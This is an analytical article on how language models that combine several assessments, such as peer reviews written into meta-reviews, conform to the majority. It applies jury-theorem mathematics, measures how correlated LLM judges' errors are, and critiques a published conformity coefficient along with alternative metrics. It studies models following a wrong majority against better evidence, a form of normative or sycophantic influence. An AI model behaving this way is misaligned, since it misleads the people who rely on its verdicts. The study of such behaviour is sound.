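# Conformity to the Majority in Language Models That Weigh Several Assessments at Once

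## When does agreeing with the majority count as conformity?

Language models often have to combine several opinions about the same thing into one verdict. Suppose a conference gives a model five peer reviews of a submitted paper, three recommending acceptance and two recommending rejection, and asks it to write a summary and decide. If the model accepts the paper, the decision alone doesn't show whether it used good judgment or just counted recommendations. Agreement among three informed reviewers is usually some evidence that a paper is good, but the model may have passed over a fatal error that one of the two dissenters found in the main proof.

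The model in this example is an *aggregator*, which reads several assessments and produces one verdict, answer or summary. An *assessment* is one of its inputs. Here it is a review, but elsewhere it may be another model's answer or a retrieved document that supports an answer. A *meta-review* is the text and accept-or-reject decision that sum up several reviews of one paper. The *majority* is the verdict that more than half of the assessments support, which is acceptance in this case. *Conformity* is movement toward the majority's verdict beyond what the majority's evidence warrants. It is hard to identify mainly because judging whether a movement is excessive requires some idea of how large it should be.

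The model can receive the five reviews in several ways. In *joint presentation*, a single prompt (the text the model receives) contains all of them. In *sequential presentation*, the model reads one review at a time and updates a running judgment. In *independent presentation*, it processes each review without seeing the others, and a later step combines the results. A joint prompt shows the whole 3–2 split at once. In independent presentation, the model has no majority to follow while it processes each review, although the later step can reintroduce one, for instance by taking a vote.

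### Others' answers as evidence and as pressure

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a conformity experiment in which groups of seven to nine college men matched the length of a line against three others and announced their answers in turn. All but one of the men in each group worked for the experimenter, and those men gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The task is easy enough that people err less than 1% of the time without pressure. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority went along with its wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did.

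Asch also varied the number of opponents. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three, but the rate hardly rose beyond that, even with fifteen. When subjects had one truthful partner, they erred only a quarter as often. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the basic result with 210 people in Bern. They found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money.

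When Asch interviewed the subjects who had yielded, they gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others had gone along to avoid spoiling his results. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named these two kinds of influence. *Informational influence* is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". *Normative influence* is an influence to meet others' positive expectations, which in practice means going along to be accepted.

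To separate the two, they ran versions of Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. In one version, the student sat face to face with three confederates. In another, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons, while a hidden accomplice controlled the lights that seemed to show everyone else's answers. Over two series of trials, the students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. In a further anonymous version, the average rose to 12.47, even though the experiment offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. Writing down an answer before seeing anyone else's reduced the anonymous average from 5.92 to 1.37.

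Students who answered anonymously still made an average of 5.92 errors, while Asch's subjects averaged fewer than one when they worked alone, so something other than being watched by the group was influencing the students. Deutsch and Gerard attributed these errors to informational influence, though they conceded that many of the students had not realized their answers were anonymous, so some social pressure probably remained. They also pointed out that informational influence does not require a group. A person who judges two lines by eye and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result may well change her mind, even though the instrument puts no social pressure on her.

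That example applies fairly easily to language models. We don't know whether a model has anything like a wish for acceptance, but researchers can still test for normative influence by keeping the evidence fixed, changing only the social setting, and checking whether the answer changes. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*.

For an aggregator whose job is to find the correct verdict, normative influence is generally a fault, since a wish to please the reviewers has no bearing on whether the proof works. Informational influence can also be a fault. A model can treat the reviewers' recommendations purely as evidence and still give them far too much weight, for example by counting one opinion five times because five people repeated it. That is conformity too, even without a social motive. So the amount of influence matters as well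 as the kind, and the amount can be analysed with some old and quite simple mathematics.

### What a majority is worth

The Marquis de Condorcet published the central result, his jury theorem, in 1785. Its modern form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the votes are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows.

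If five reviewers are each independently right 70% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, almost fourteen percentage points more often than any one reviewer. An aggregator with no other information about the paper should follow the majority.

The 83.7% is the probability that a panel's majority is right, calculated before anyone has seen the votes. An aggregator has seen them, so it needs the probability that the majority is right given this particular split, as List (2004) explains in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. Suppose that before the reviews arrive the submission is as likely to deserve acceptance as rejection, so the odds are 1 to 1. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time recommends acceptance with probability 0.7 if the submission deserves it and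 0.3 if it does not. Each recommendation to accept therefore multiplies the odds for acceptance by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each recommendation to reject divides them by the same number. In a 3–2 split for acceptance, two of the acceptances cancel the two rejections, and the remaining one brings the odds to 2.33 to 1. The probability that the majority is right is therefore 70%, the same as for a single reviewer.

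If each voter is right with probability p and the majority leads by m votes, the majority is right with probability pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ). For example, a unanimous panel of five leads by five votes, so if p is 0.7, the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

I use *own reading* to mean the verdict the aggregating model would reach without the reviewers' recommendations. Suppose this reading is right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and is independent of the reviewers' errors. When it disagrees with the majority, the combined odds are the larger odds divided by the smaller. Against a 3–2 majority, that gives 4/2.33, or 1.71 to 1 in favour of the model's own reading, a probability of 63%. Against a 4–1 majority, the reviewers' odds are 2.33 cubed, or 12.7 to 1, and dividing by 4 leaves 3.18 to 1 in favour of the majority,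 a probability of 76%. The model should therefore keep its own view against the 3–2 majority and accept the verdict of the 4–1 majority.

| Split | Odds for the majority | Chance that the majority is right | The same chance when an 80% reliable reading disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 2.33 to 1 | 70% | 37% |
| 4–1 | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% | 76% |
| 5–0 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% | 94.5% |

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the general rule behind this. When voters differ in reliability and err independently, and the two answers start out equally likely, the most accurate procedure is a weighted vote in which each voter's weight is the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. A 70% reviewer then gets a weight of 0.85 and the model's reading gets 1.39, so the model's reading should count roughly 1.6 times as much as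 a reviewer's. In their example, two members of a group of five are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best members decide gives 90% accuracy, a simple majority gives 87.7%, and a weighted vote gives 92.7%. The weaker voters improve accuracy as long as their votes mostly serve to break ties between the stronger ones.

Two complications matter especially for peer review. The first is the starting odds. Condorcet's own formula assumes that they are even, and List shows that they belong in the calculation as a separate term. If only one submission in four deserves acceptance, the odds for acceptance start at 1 to 3, and a 3–2 vote in favour raises them only to 2.33 to 3, or a 44% chance that the paper deserves acceptance. A model would therefore be right to reject the paper even though most of the reviewers favoured it.

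The other complication is that reviews give reasons as well as recommendations, and a model can check those reasons. In the opening case, three recommendations to accept and one ordinary recommendation to reject leave the odds at 5.4 to 1 for acceptance. Suppose the fifth review points to an error in the proof, the model confirms the error, and such errors are twenty times as common in papers that deserve rejection as in papers that deserve acceptance. The odds are then nearly 4 to 1 for rejection. A model that accepts the paper anyway, because three of the five reviewers recommended it, is conforming in the sense defined above.

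List also draws a strange consequence from the formula. Because only the size of the lead counts, a vote of 507 to 493 (a lead of 14) is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. Hardly anyone would act on that, and part of the reason must be that hardly anyone believes a thousand voters really make up their minds independently.

### Voters who make the same mistakes

In these calculations, reviewers are independent if, given whether the paper deserves acceptance, learning that one reviewer was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. Reviewers who never speak to each other can still fail this condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who vote in secret may share evidence, concepts, methods and even the heat of the room, and anything that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others.

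The most obvious common cause of reviewers' assessments of a paper is the paper itself. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove that as a jury that shares the same evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In their example, a gust of wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors does not help.

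Misleading manuscripts reduce the reliability of large majorities most. Suppose, for example, that one manuscript in ten would mislead even an ideal reader, perhaps because its data were invented, and that each reviewer reaches the ideal reader's verdict 75% of the time. Each reviewer is then still right 70% of the time overall, and so is a 3–2 majority. But the accuracy of a 4–1 majority drops from 92.7% to 87.1%, and that of a unanimous one from 98.6% to 89.7%, which no number of further reviewers can raise above 90%. If the model has only the same manuscript, it runs the same risk of being misled as the reviewers, and with these numbers it should still keep its own verdict against a 3–2 majority and adopt the verdict of a 4–1 majority.

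The advice does change when the reviewers share a source of error that the model does not. Imagine that all four members of a 4–1 majority took their opinion from the same enthusiastic blog post. Their four votes now carry the information of one, the lone dissenter cancels it, and the model's 80% reading stands unopposed. (Dependence can also run the other way. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters of whom one, nobody knows which, is bound to be wrong. If that panel is unanimous, it is certainly mistaken.)

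When language models are the assessors, their assessments seem to fall very far short of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put the same questions to nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they had to pick the better of two explanations. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items, and the most common label from 100 people served as the correct answer for each item. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the models had to say which of two responses to a request is better.

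Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong, then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors. The estimate of independent votes uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for survey samples. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which ranges from k when φ is 0 to 1 when φ is 1. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges came to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6.

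| Test | Effective votes of nine | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On three of the four tests, one judge alone did better than all nine voting together, and on the fourth the panel's lead was too small to mean anything. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because picking the best judge requires the correct answers. Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench, so someone choosing a judge in advance might have chosen a worse one. Comparing the panel with independent voters avoids this problem. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones and no correlation beyond what the difficulty of the items would produce. On MNLI, the simulated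 majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 points above the real panel.

The figures for unanimous votes matter most to an aggregator. All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. All nine models missed the correct label on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

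Some of the models' shared errors on contested items may be shared disagreements with a divided public, because the "correct" answer is only the most popular human one. This does not fully explain the result, since the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem either. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the strongest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made the result slightly worse, at 1.94 votes.

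Repeated answers from one model provide even less independent evidence. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled repeated verdicts from single models and took the majority. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between two responses, the errors of repeated Qwen3 verdicts were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, and those of MiniMax models at 0.66 to 0.71. By Kish's formula, five verdicts with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, so a prompt with five concurring answers from such a model gives an aggregator about as much evidence as a prompt with one.

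These numbers don't transfer directly to human reviewers of scientific papers, because the tasks were short classifications and the judges were models released in 2024 and 2025. Kohli's rough estimate for human annotators on the same items was 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes out of ten, much higher than for the models but still well below ten. The direction of the correction does transfer. The more the assessors' errors overlap, the less evidence a large majority provides, and the sooner an aggregator with good evidence of its own should stop deferring to it.

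### Agreement is not enough

In the earlier example, five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and the model's own reading is right 80% of the time. If the model weighs everything perfectly, it follows majorities of 4–1 and 5–0 but trusts its own reading when the reviewers split 3–2. Over many papers, it will agree with the majority 83% of the time and be right 88% of the time. A second model that always copies the majority will be right 83.7% of the time. The two models differ only on the 17% of papers where a 3–2 majority contradicts the first model's reading. If that reading were right only 60% of the time, perfect weighing would mean siding with the majority on every paper.

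A high rate of agreement with the majority therefore does not by itself show conformity. Agreement of 83% can be ideal, and so can agreement of 100%, depending on how good the reviewers are, how far their errors overlap and what other information the model has. The conformity coefficient proposed for meta-reviews in 2025 helps by measuring how often the agreeing decisions are correct, but that figure also depends on the accuracy of the majority itself. Distinguishing conformity from justified agreement requires cases where the better evidence supports the minority, and where the model can reach the minority's verdict when it does not see the count but gives the majority's verdict when it does.

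## What does the conformity coefficient for meta-reviews measure?

In March 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to score how strongly a model follows the majority of reviewers when it writes a meta-review. Their conformity coefficient, κ, is unrelated to Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters. It improves on a simple agreement rate by accounting for whether the agreements are correct. But κ is a poor measure of conformity, and the published values are so low that they are hard to reconcile with other studies' findings on peer review.

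### From review scores to κ

The calculation starts by turning each reviewer's score into a vote. A score of 6 or more out of 10 counts as a vote to accept, and anything lower as a vote to reject. Each paper then has three verdicts. V is the majority vote of the reviewers, T is the conference's decision, and F is the decision the model makes after reading the reviews. Chen and colleagues treat T as the correct answer.

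Two sets of papers follow from these verdicts. Φ contains the papers where the majority matched the conference's decision (V = T), and Ψ contains those where the majority matched the model's decision (V = F). The coefficient is the share of Ψ that also belongs to Φ:

κ = |Φ ∩ Ψ| / |Ψ|

The vertical bars stand for the number of papers in a set, and Φ ∩ Ψ is the set of papers in both Φ and Ψ.

Chen and colleagues print one case in full, a submission about a more physically realistic way to vary the colours of training images. Its three reviewers gave it 7, 7 and 3, so V is acceptance. The area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews and writes the meta-review, shared the third reviewer's doubts about the experiments and rejected the submission, so T is rejection. A model that received all three reviews in one prompt accepted it. The submission therefore belongs to Ψ but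 not to Φ, and it lowers κ by adding one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. If the conference had accepted the submission, it would have added one to both. If the model had rejected it, it would not have entered the calculation.

Chen and colleagues ran this test on 50 papers with GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, both weak models by the standards of late 2026. With joint presentation, κ was 0.125 for GPT-3.5 and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1.00 for the human decisions. Chen and colleagues interpreted a higher κ as less conformity, so they took the two low values as signs of strong conformity to the majority.

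### The papers behind the test

The 50 papers came from PeerSum, a dataset built from public peer reviews at two large machine learning conferences (Li, Hovy and Lau, 2023, *Summarizing Multiple Documents with Conversational Structure for Meta-Review Generation*). It holds 9,835 submissions to ICLR from 2018 to 2022 and 5,158 to NeurIPS from 2021 and 2022. Each entry includes the paper's abstract, its reviews, the discussion and the area chair's meta-review. It also records each official reviewer's rating and confidence, and whether the conference accepted the paper.

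PeerSum suits a study of conformity fairly well because it contains real disagreements with known outcomes. In 13.6% of the entries, at least two official reviewers gave ratings more than four points apart. But the human meta-reviews are not always good examples of how to handle such conflicts. When Li and colleagues had two volunteers check 40 of these entries, only 23 of the meta-reviews mentioned the conflicting views.

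The NeurIPS part of the dataset may also overrepresent accepted papers. NeurIPS authors choose whether to make their reviews public, and they seldom do so when their paper is rejected. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) counts about 4,562 accepted papers with public reviews at NeurIPS 2024 and only 268 rejected ones, although the conference rejected roughly four papers for each one it accepted. If the NeurIPS papers in PeerSum have similar proportions, a model that accepted all of them would be right about 94% of the time.

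### Accuracy under another name

A paper is in both Φ and Ψ when the majority, the conference and the model all reached the same verdict. κ divides the number of these papers by the number where the model agreed with the majority, whether or not the conference did. So κ is the model's accuracy, judged against the conference's verdicts, on the papers where it agreed with the majority.

The human score is 1.00 because the decision under test in the human row is the conference's own decision, which makes F and T identical. Whenever the chair agrees with the majority, the chair is right by definition. κ is therefore 1 whether the chair weighed every argument or only counted votes, so the score isn't evidence of how people make these decisions.

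A model that always copies the majority agrees with it on every paper, so its κ equals the majority's accuracy. The table compares κ for several hypothetical ways of deciding, assuming the majority was right on 40 of the 50 papers. Where a method involves chance, the table gives the average κ. The independent judge is right on 80% of papers, whether or not the majority is right. The last row shows a pattern of decisions that would produce the κ published for GPT-3.5.

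| Way of deciding | Agreements with the majority | Correct agreements | κ | Correct decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conference's own decisions | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Independent judge, right 80% of the time | 34 | 32 | 0.94 | 40 |
| Always copying the majority | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Flipping a fair coin | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 25 |
| A pattern that gives κ = 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 4 |

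The measure has some merit here. The independent judge and the copier make the same number of correct decisions, but the judge has the higher κ. Chen and colleagues wanted this difference because a copier's agreement adds no independent evidence.

The coin spoils this neat ordering. It pays no attention to the reviewers, so it can't conform to them, and yet it has the same κ as the copier, who does nothing else. The reason is easiest to see with odds. Let a be the share of papers on which the majority is right, x the share of those papers on which the model agrees with it, and y the share of the majority's mistakes on which the model also agrees. Then

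κ / (1 − κ) = a / (1 − a) × x / y

x and y are both 1 for the copier and both one half for the coin. In either case x/y is 1, and κ equals a. κ depends on x and y only through their ratio, so it doesn't measure how often the model sides with the majority.

The same equation limits how far conformity can lower κ. A model with any useful judgment agrees with the majority more readily when the majority is right than when it is wrong, so x is larger than y and κ is above a. If a steady pull toward the majority then changes some of the model's decisions, x and y both rise toward 1, and κ falls toward a but never below it. κ is below a only if the model agrees more readily with the majority's mistakes than with its correct verdicts. When a is 0.8, a κ of 0.125 means the model is 28 times as likely to agree with a mistake as with a correct verdict.

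Leniency can produce a milder version of this. Suppose all ten of the majority's mistakes were acceptances, as were 16 of its 40 correct verdicts. A model that accepts every paper would then agree with the majority on 26 papers and be right on 16 of them, for a κ of 0.62. Chen and colleagues' reading of κ implies that this model conforms more than the copier, even though its verdicts don't depend on the votes.

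The example resembles real cases. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, examined papers that ICLR rejected but that models had predicted, from the review text, would be accepted. These papers tended to have fairly good scores from most reviewers and a very low score from another. Reviewers are also polite, and Wen found more positive than negative words even in the reviews of rejected papers. A model could accept the colour-augmentation paper because its reviews sound friendly overall, without giving any weight to the two-to-one majority.

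### Working back from 0.125

A κ of 0.125 means that seven in eight of GPT-3.5's agreements with the majority were wrong. The number of agreements must be a multiple of eight, because with 50 papers or fewer no other count gives the 0.1250 that Chen and colleagues report to four decimal places. GPT-3.5 could agree wrongly only on papers where the majority was wrong. If the majority was right on 40 of the 50 papers, there were at most ten wrong agreements. Sixteen agreements would include 14 wrong ones, so in that case there must have been eight, one right and seven wrong.

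GPT-3.5 would then have disagreed with the majority on 42 of the 50 papers, which is the opposite of conformity. It would also have made only four correct decisions out of 50, and on 39 of the 42 papers the majority would have been right and the model wrong. If the model had instead copied the majority every time, κ would have risen from 0.125 to 0.80. Under Chen and colleagues' reading, this would have been a large drop in conformity.

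The alternative is that the majority was wrong much more often. The next table gives the largest number of agreements that fits each published value, for different numbers of mistakes by the majority.

| Papers out of 50 on which the majority was wrong | Most agreements for GPT-3.5 (κ = 0.125) | Most agreements for Qwen2.5-7B (κ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 25 | 24 | 32 |
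| 28 | 32 | 36 |
| 35 | 40 | 44 |

GPT-3.5 could have sided with the majority on more than half of the papers only if the majority was wrong on at least 28 of them. The majority of reviewers would then have been worse than a coin flip at predicting the conference's decisions.

Real majorities are mistaken much less often. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews* (Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee, 2020) collected ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2019 and used the same cut-off between 5 and 6. The majority vote differed from the chair's decision on only 14.8% of the papers, or about seven in 50, so a pure copier of the majority would have had a κ of about 0.85. If Chen and colleagues drew their 50 papers at random from a similar pool, the chance of 28 or more mistaken majorities would be less than one in a billion.

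More recent reviews support the same conclusion. Wen predicted ICLR 2025 decisions with a single rule, acceptance if the average score exceeds 5.8, and matched 90.65% of them. The figure isn't strictly comparable, because an average isn't a majority vote and Wen counted papers that their authors withdrew after review as rejections, but it still makes a sample in which reviewers are mostly wrong unlikely. Accuracy fell to about 50% on borderline papers with conflicting scores, so in a sample of only such papers, the majority might be wrong half the time. Even then, GPT-3.5 could have agreed with the majority on at most 24 papers.

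It is also implausible that GPT-3.5 decided only four of 50 papers correctly. When Wen gave newer models the scores and reviews together, their accuracy ranged from 75% for Qwen-turbo to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 is weaker than these models, but a weaker model's accuracy should fall toward the 50% expected from guessing, not to 8%. To be wrong that reliably, a model would need good information about the right answer and would have to consistently give the other one.

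### What could explain the figures

Chen and colleagues' appendix lacks the numbers that would settle the matter. It gives the cut-off of 6 and describes the 300 randomly selected papers in the main experiment, but it does not report how they chose the 50 papers for the conformity test, how many papers fell into Φ or Ψ, or how often either model was right overall.

It also contains no rule for ties. Li and colleagues report an average of 3.51 official reviews per paper for ICLR and 3.67 for NeurIPS, so many papers must have an even number of reviewers, and some of these will split 2–2. These papers have no majority, so V depends on how the analyst chooses to treat them. Ties could change V considerably in a sample of 50, but they don't account for the published value. Suppose ten papers were tied, the analyst's convention gave the wrong answer on all ten, and the majority was wrong on seven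 others. That makes 17 mistakes, which allow at most 16 agreements.

Deliberate selection is a better explanation. Someone studying conformity has good reason to look for papers where the majority was wrong, since following it does harm in those cases. If the majority was wrong on 42 of the 50 papers, GPT-3.5 could have agreed with it on 48, and a κ of 0.125 would describe a model that almost always follows the reviewers, even when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-3.5 would then be broadly right, but the κ would mostly reflect the choice of papers. A model that always copied the majority would have a κ of 0.16 on this sample and about 0.85 on an ordinary one.

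Alternatively, the calculation may have differed from the printed formula. The values would be unsurprising if κ were the share of the model's *departures* from the majority that were correct. Human decisions would still have a value of 1.00. GPT-3.5 could have departed from the majority on eight papers, been right on one of them, and still decided 34 of the 50 correctly, assuming again that the majority was right on 40. This is a guess, and nothing in the appendix supports it. It would also reverse the finding, because a model whose departures are mostly mistakes should follow the majority more often.

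If the majority's accuracy was close to normal, the samples behind κ were also very small. With one correct agreement out of eight, the exact 95% confidence interval for κ runs from 0.003 to 0.53. If one of the wrong agreements had been correct, GPT-3.5's κ would have been 0.25, the same as Qwen2.5-7B's, so a single paper may account for the whole difference between the two models.

### The conference's decision as the right answer

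Even complete counts would leave another problem, because κ treats the conference's decision as the truth about a paper. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. NeurIPS (2021) reported in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that the committees reached different outcomes on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

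A model should be compared with a person who does the same task, but the human row in Chen and colleagues' test compares the conference's decisions with themselves. A useful human baseline would come from a second area chair who reads the same reviews and decides without knowing the outcome. That chair's κ would almost certainly be below 1. We can't take the value from the NeurIPS experiment, because its two committees had different reviewers as well as different chairs, and two chairs with identical reviews would presumably disagree less often.

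Area chairs may also conform. In *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs for ICLR. Some actively joined the discussion and argued for papers they thought promising, while others were less involved and deferred to the reviewers' consensus. Li and colleagues quote a meta-review from PeerSum in which the chair mentions "sticking to the reviewers' decisions".

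Suppose most reviewers overlook a fatal error in a proof and the chair defers to them. The conference accepts the paper, and this decision counts as the correct answer even though it resulted from human conformity. V and T therefore agree, and a model that follows the majority gets credit for a correct agreement. A model that notices the error and rejects the paper gets no credit, because the paper drops out of its Ψ.

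Chairs can also depart from the majority for reasons that weren't in the model's prompt. Chen and colleagues left out the authors' replies and the public comments to keep the prompts short, but a chair could read both, along with the paper itself. Li and colleagues had volunteers trace the wording of 60 human meta-reviews back to the reviews, discussions and abstract. The volunteers could trace about 80% of the words when the reviewers broadly agreed, but only 73% when the ratings conflicted sharply. So chairs seem to add somewhat more of their own material when a majority is most likely to be overruled. A model that sides with the majority because the reviews in its prompt support it isn't conforming, even if the chair had a good reason to decide otherwise.

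### What the published values can support

Taken at face value, the results show that when GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B agreed with most of the reviewers, its decision usually differed from the conference's. Anyone who took that agreement as reassurance about these 50 papers would have been misled. The colour-augmentation paper also shows that a model can side with two favourable reviewers on a paper that the chair rejected because of a third reviewer's objections.

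The results don't establish how often either model agreed with the majority, or whether the majority's votes influenced it. They also don't establish which model conforms more, since a higher κ may come from resisting the majority's mistakes or from following more of its correct verdicts. The same ambiguity affects the rise in κ that Chen and colleagues report for their step-by-step method.

The version of PeerSum on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes the ratings and the acceptance decision for every paper, so anyone with a list of the 50 papers could work out how often the majority was right. With the model's decisions as well, they could calculate x and y, and from those its rate of agreement. To detect a pull toward the majority, they would still need to know what the model decides on the same papers without seeing the reviewers' verdicts, and κ doesn't include those decisions.

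## Which other measures reveal a pull toward the majority?

Other measures separately score the cases where the majority is wrong, or compare the model's decisions with and without the reviews. These measures can rank the same models differently, as an invented example shows.

### Three models and 100 papers

Suppose the majority of reviewers judges 80 of 100 papers correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. Model A copies the majority every time. Model B ignores the reviews and judges 80% of the papers in each group correctly. Model C agrees with all 80 correct majorities and with half of the 20 incorrect ones.

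Model B then agrees with the majority on 64 of the papers that the majority gets right and on 4 that it gets wrong. Its κ, the share of agreements that are correct, is 64/68, or 0.94. Model C agrees with the majority on 90 papers and is correct on 80 of them, so its κ is 0.89.

| Measure | Model A (copies) | Model B (ignores) | Model C (follows selectively) |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
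| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Wrong majorities followed | 100% | 20% | 50% |

Model B has the best κ, but Model C makes the most correct decisions. Models A and B are equally accurate, although A depends entirely on the reviewers and B does not depend on them at all.

The bottom row, the share of wrong majorities that the model sides with, is the most direct measure of harm. It separates A from B, but B still scores 20% without having looked at any reviews. There are only two possible verdicts, so any mistake B makes on these papers matches the majority's. The rate therefore mixes following with independent error, and it means little without a baseline. A model that always opposed the majority would also get the best possible score, 0%, despite getting 80 of the 100 papers wrong.

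Some experiments use accuracy as the measure. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the answers and reasons of five peers, between zero and five of whom had been told to argue for a wrong answer. They then compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when it answered alone. A drop shows that the misleading peers hurt the model's performance, but not that the model adopted their answer. Some of the questions had ten options, and a model that became confused and picked a different wrong answer would lose just as much accuracy.

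### Before and after seeing the reviews

Now suppose that all three models would have given Model B's verdicts without the reviews. After seeing the reviews, Model B changes nothing, while Model A changes 32 verdicts, 16 from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. Model A's accuracy stays at 80%, so comparing its accuracy before and after would show no effect, even though it adopted the majority's verdict in every disagreement.

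Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, avoid this by counting the two kinds of change separately. Let a₀ be the model's solitary answer, a₁ its answer after it has seen the others', and t the correct answer. Then

revision rate = P(a₁ ≠ a₀)

harmful revision rate = P(a₁ ≠ t, given a₀ = t)

beneficial revision rate = P(a₁ = t, given a₀ ≠ t)

The revision rate counts all changed answers, regardless of the direction of the change. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. We assume that Model C keeps the four mistakes it made alone that match a wrong majority, and that it reaches its total of ten by giving up six correct answers.

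| Measure | Model A (copies) | Model B (ignores) | Model C (follows selectively) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision rate | 32% | 0% | 22% |
| Harmful revision rate | 20% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Beneficial revision rate | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Change in accuracy | none | none | +10 points |

Model B has the lowest rates of both harmful and beneficial revision, so it looks best on the first measure and worst on the second. Models A and C tie on beneficial revision, so both rates are needed to distinguish C, which uses the reviews well, from A, which simply follows them.

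These figures depend heavily on which cases are counted. Model A's harmful revision rate is 20% over all the papers it first got right, but 100% over those of them where the majority was wrong. For Model C, the same restriction raises the rate from 7.5% to 37.5%. Experiments that use only wrong majorities will therefore report much higher rates than studies of ordinary reviews, even for the same model. The harmful and beneficial rates also come from different questions. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, so a low beneficial rate may reflect that difficulty rather than a reluctance to accept correction.

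Other authors use different names for similar quantities. BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, assembled to test conformity, places six other agents' answers before the model's turn. Its *conformity rate* is

number of questions right alone but wrong with the group / number of questions right alone

Weng and colleagues' conformity rate is the harmful revision rate when the group gives wrong answers. They reverse the definition when the group gives correct answers, so the conformity rate becomes the beneficial revision rate.

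BenchForm also tests what happens after several rounds of discussion. In its Trust condition, the other agents answer correctly in the early rounds and wrongly in the last one. Its Doubt condition reverses this order. The *independence rate* is the share of questions the model answers correctly on its own that it also answers correctly in both conditions.

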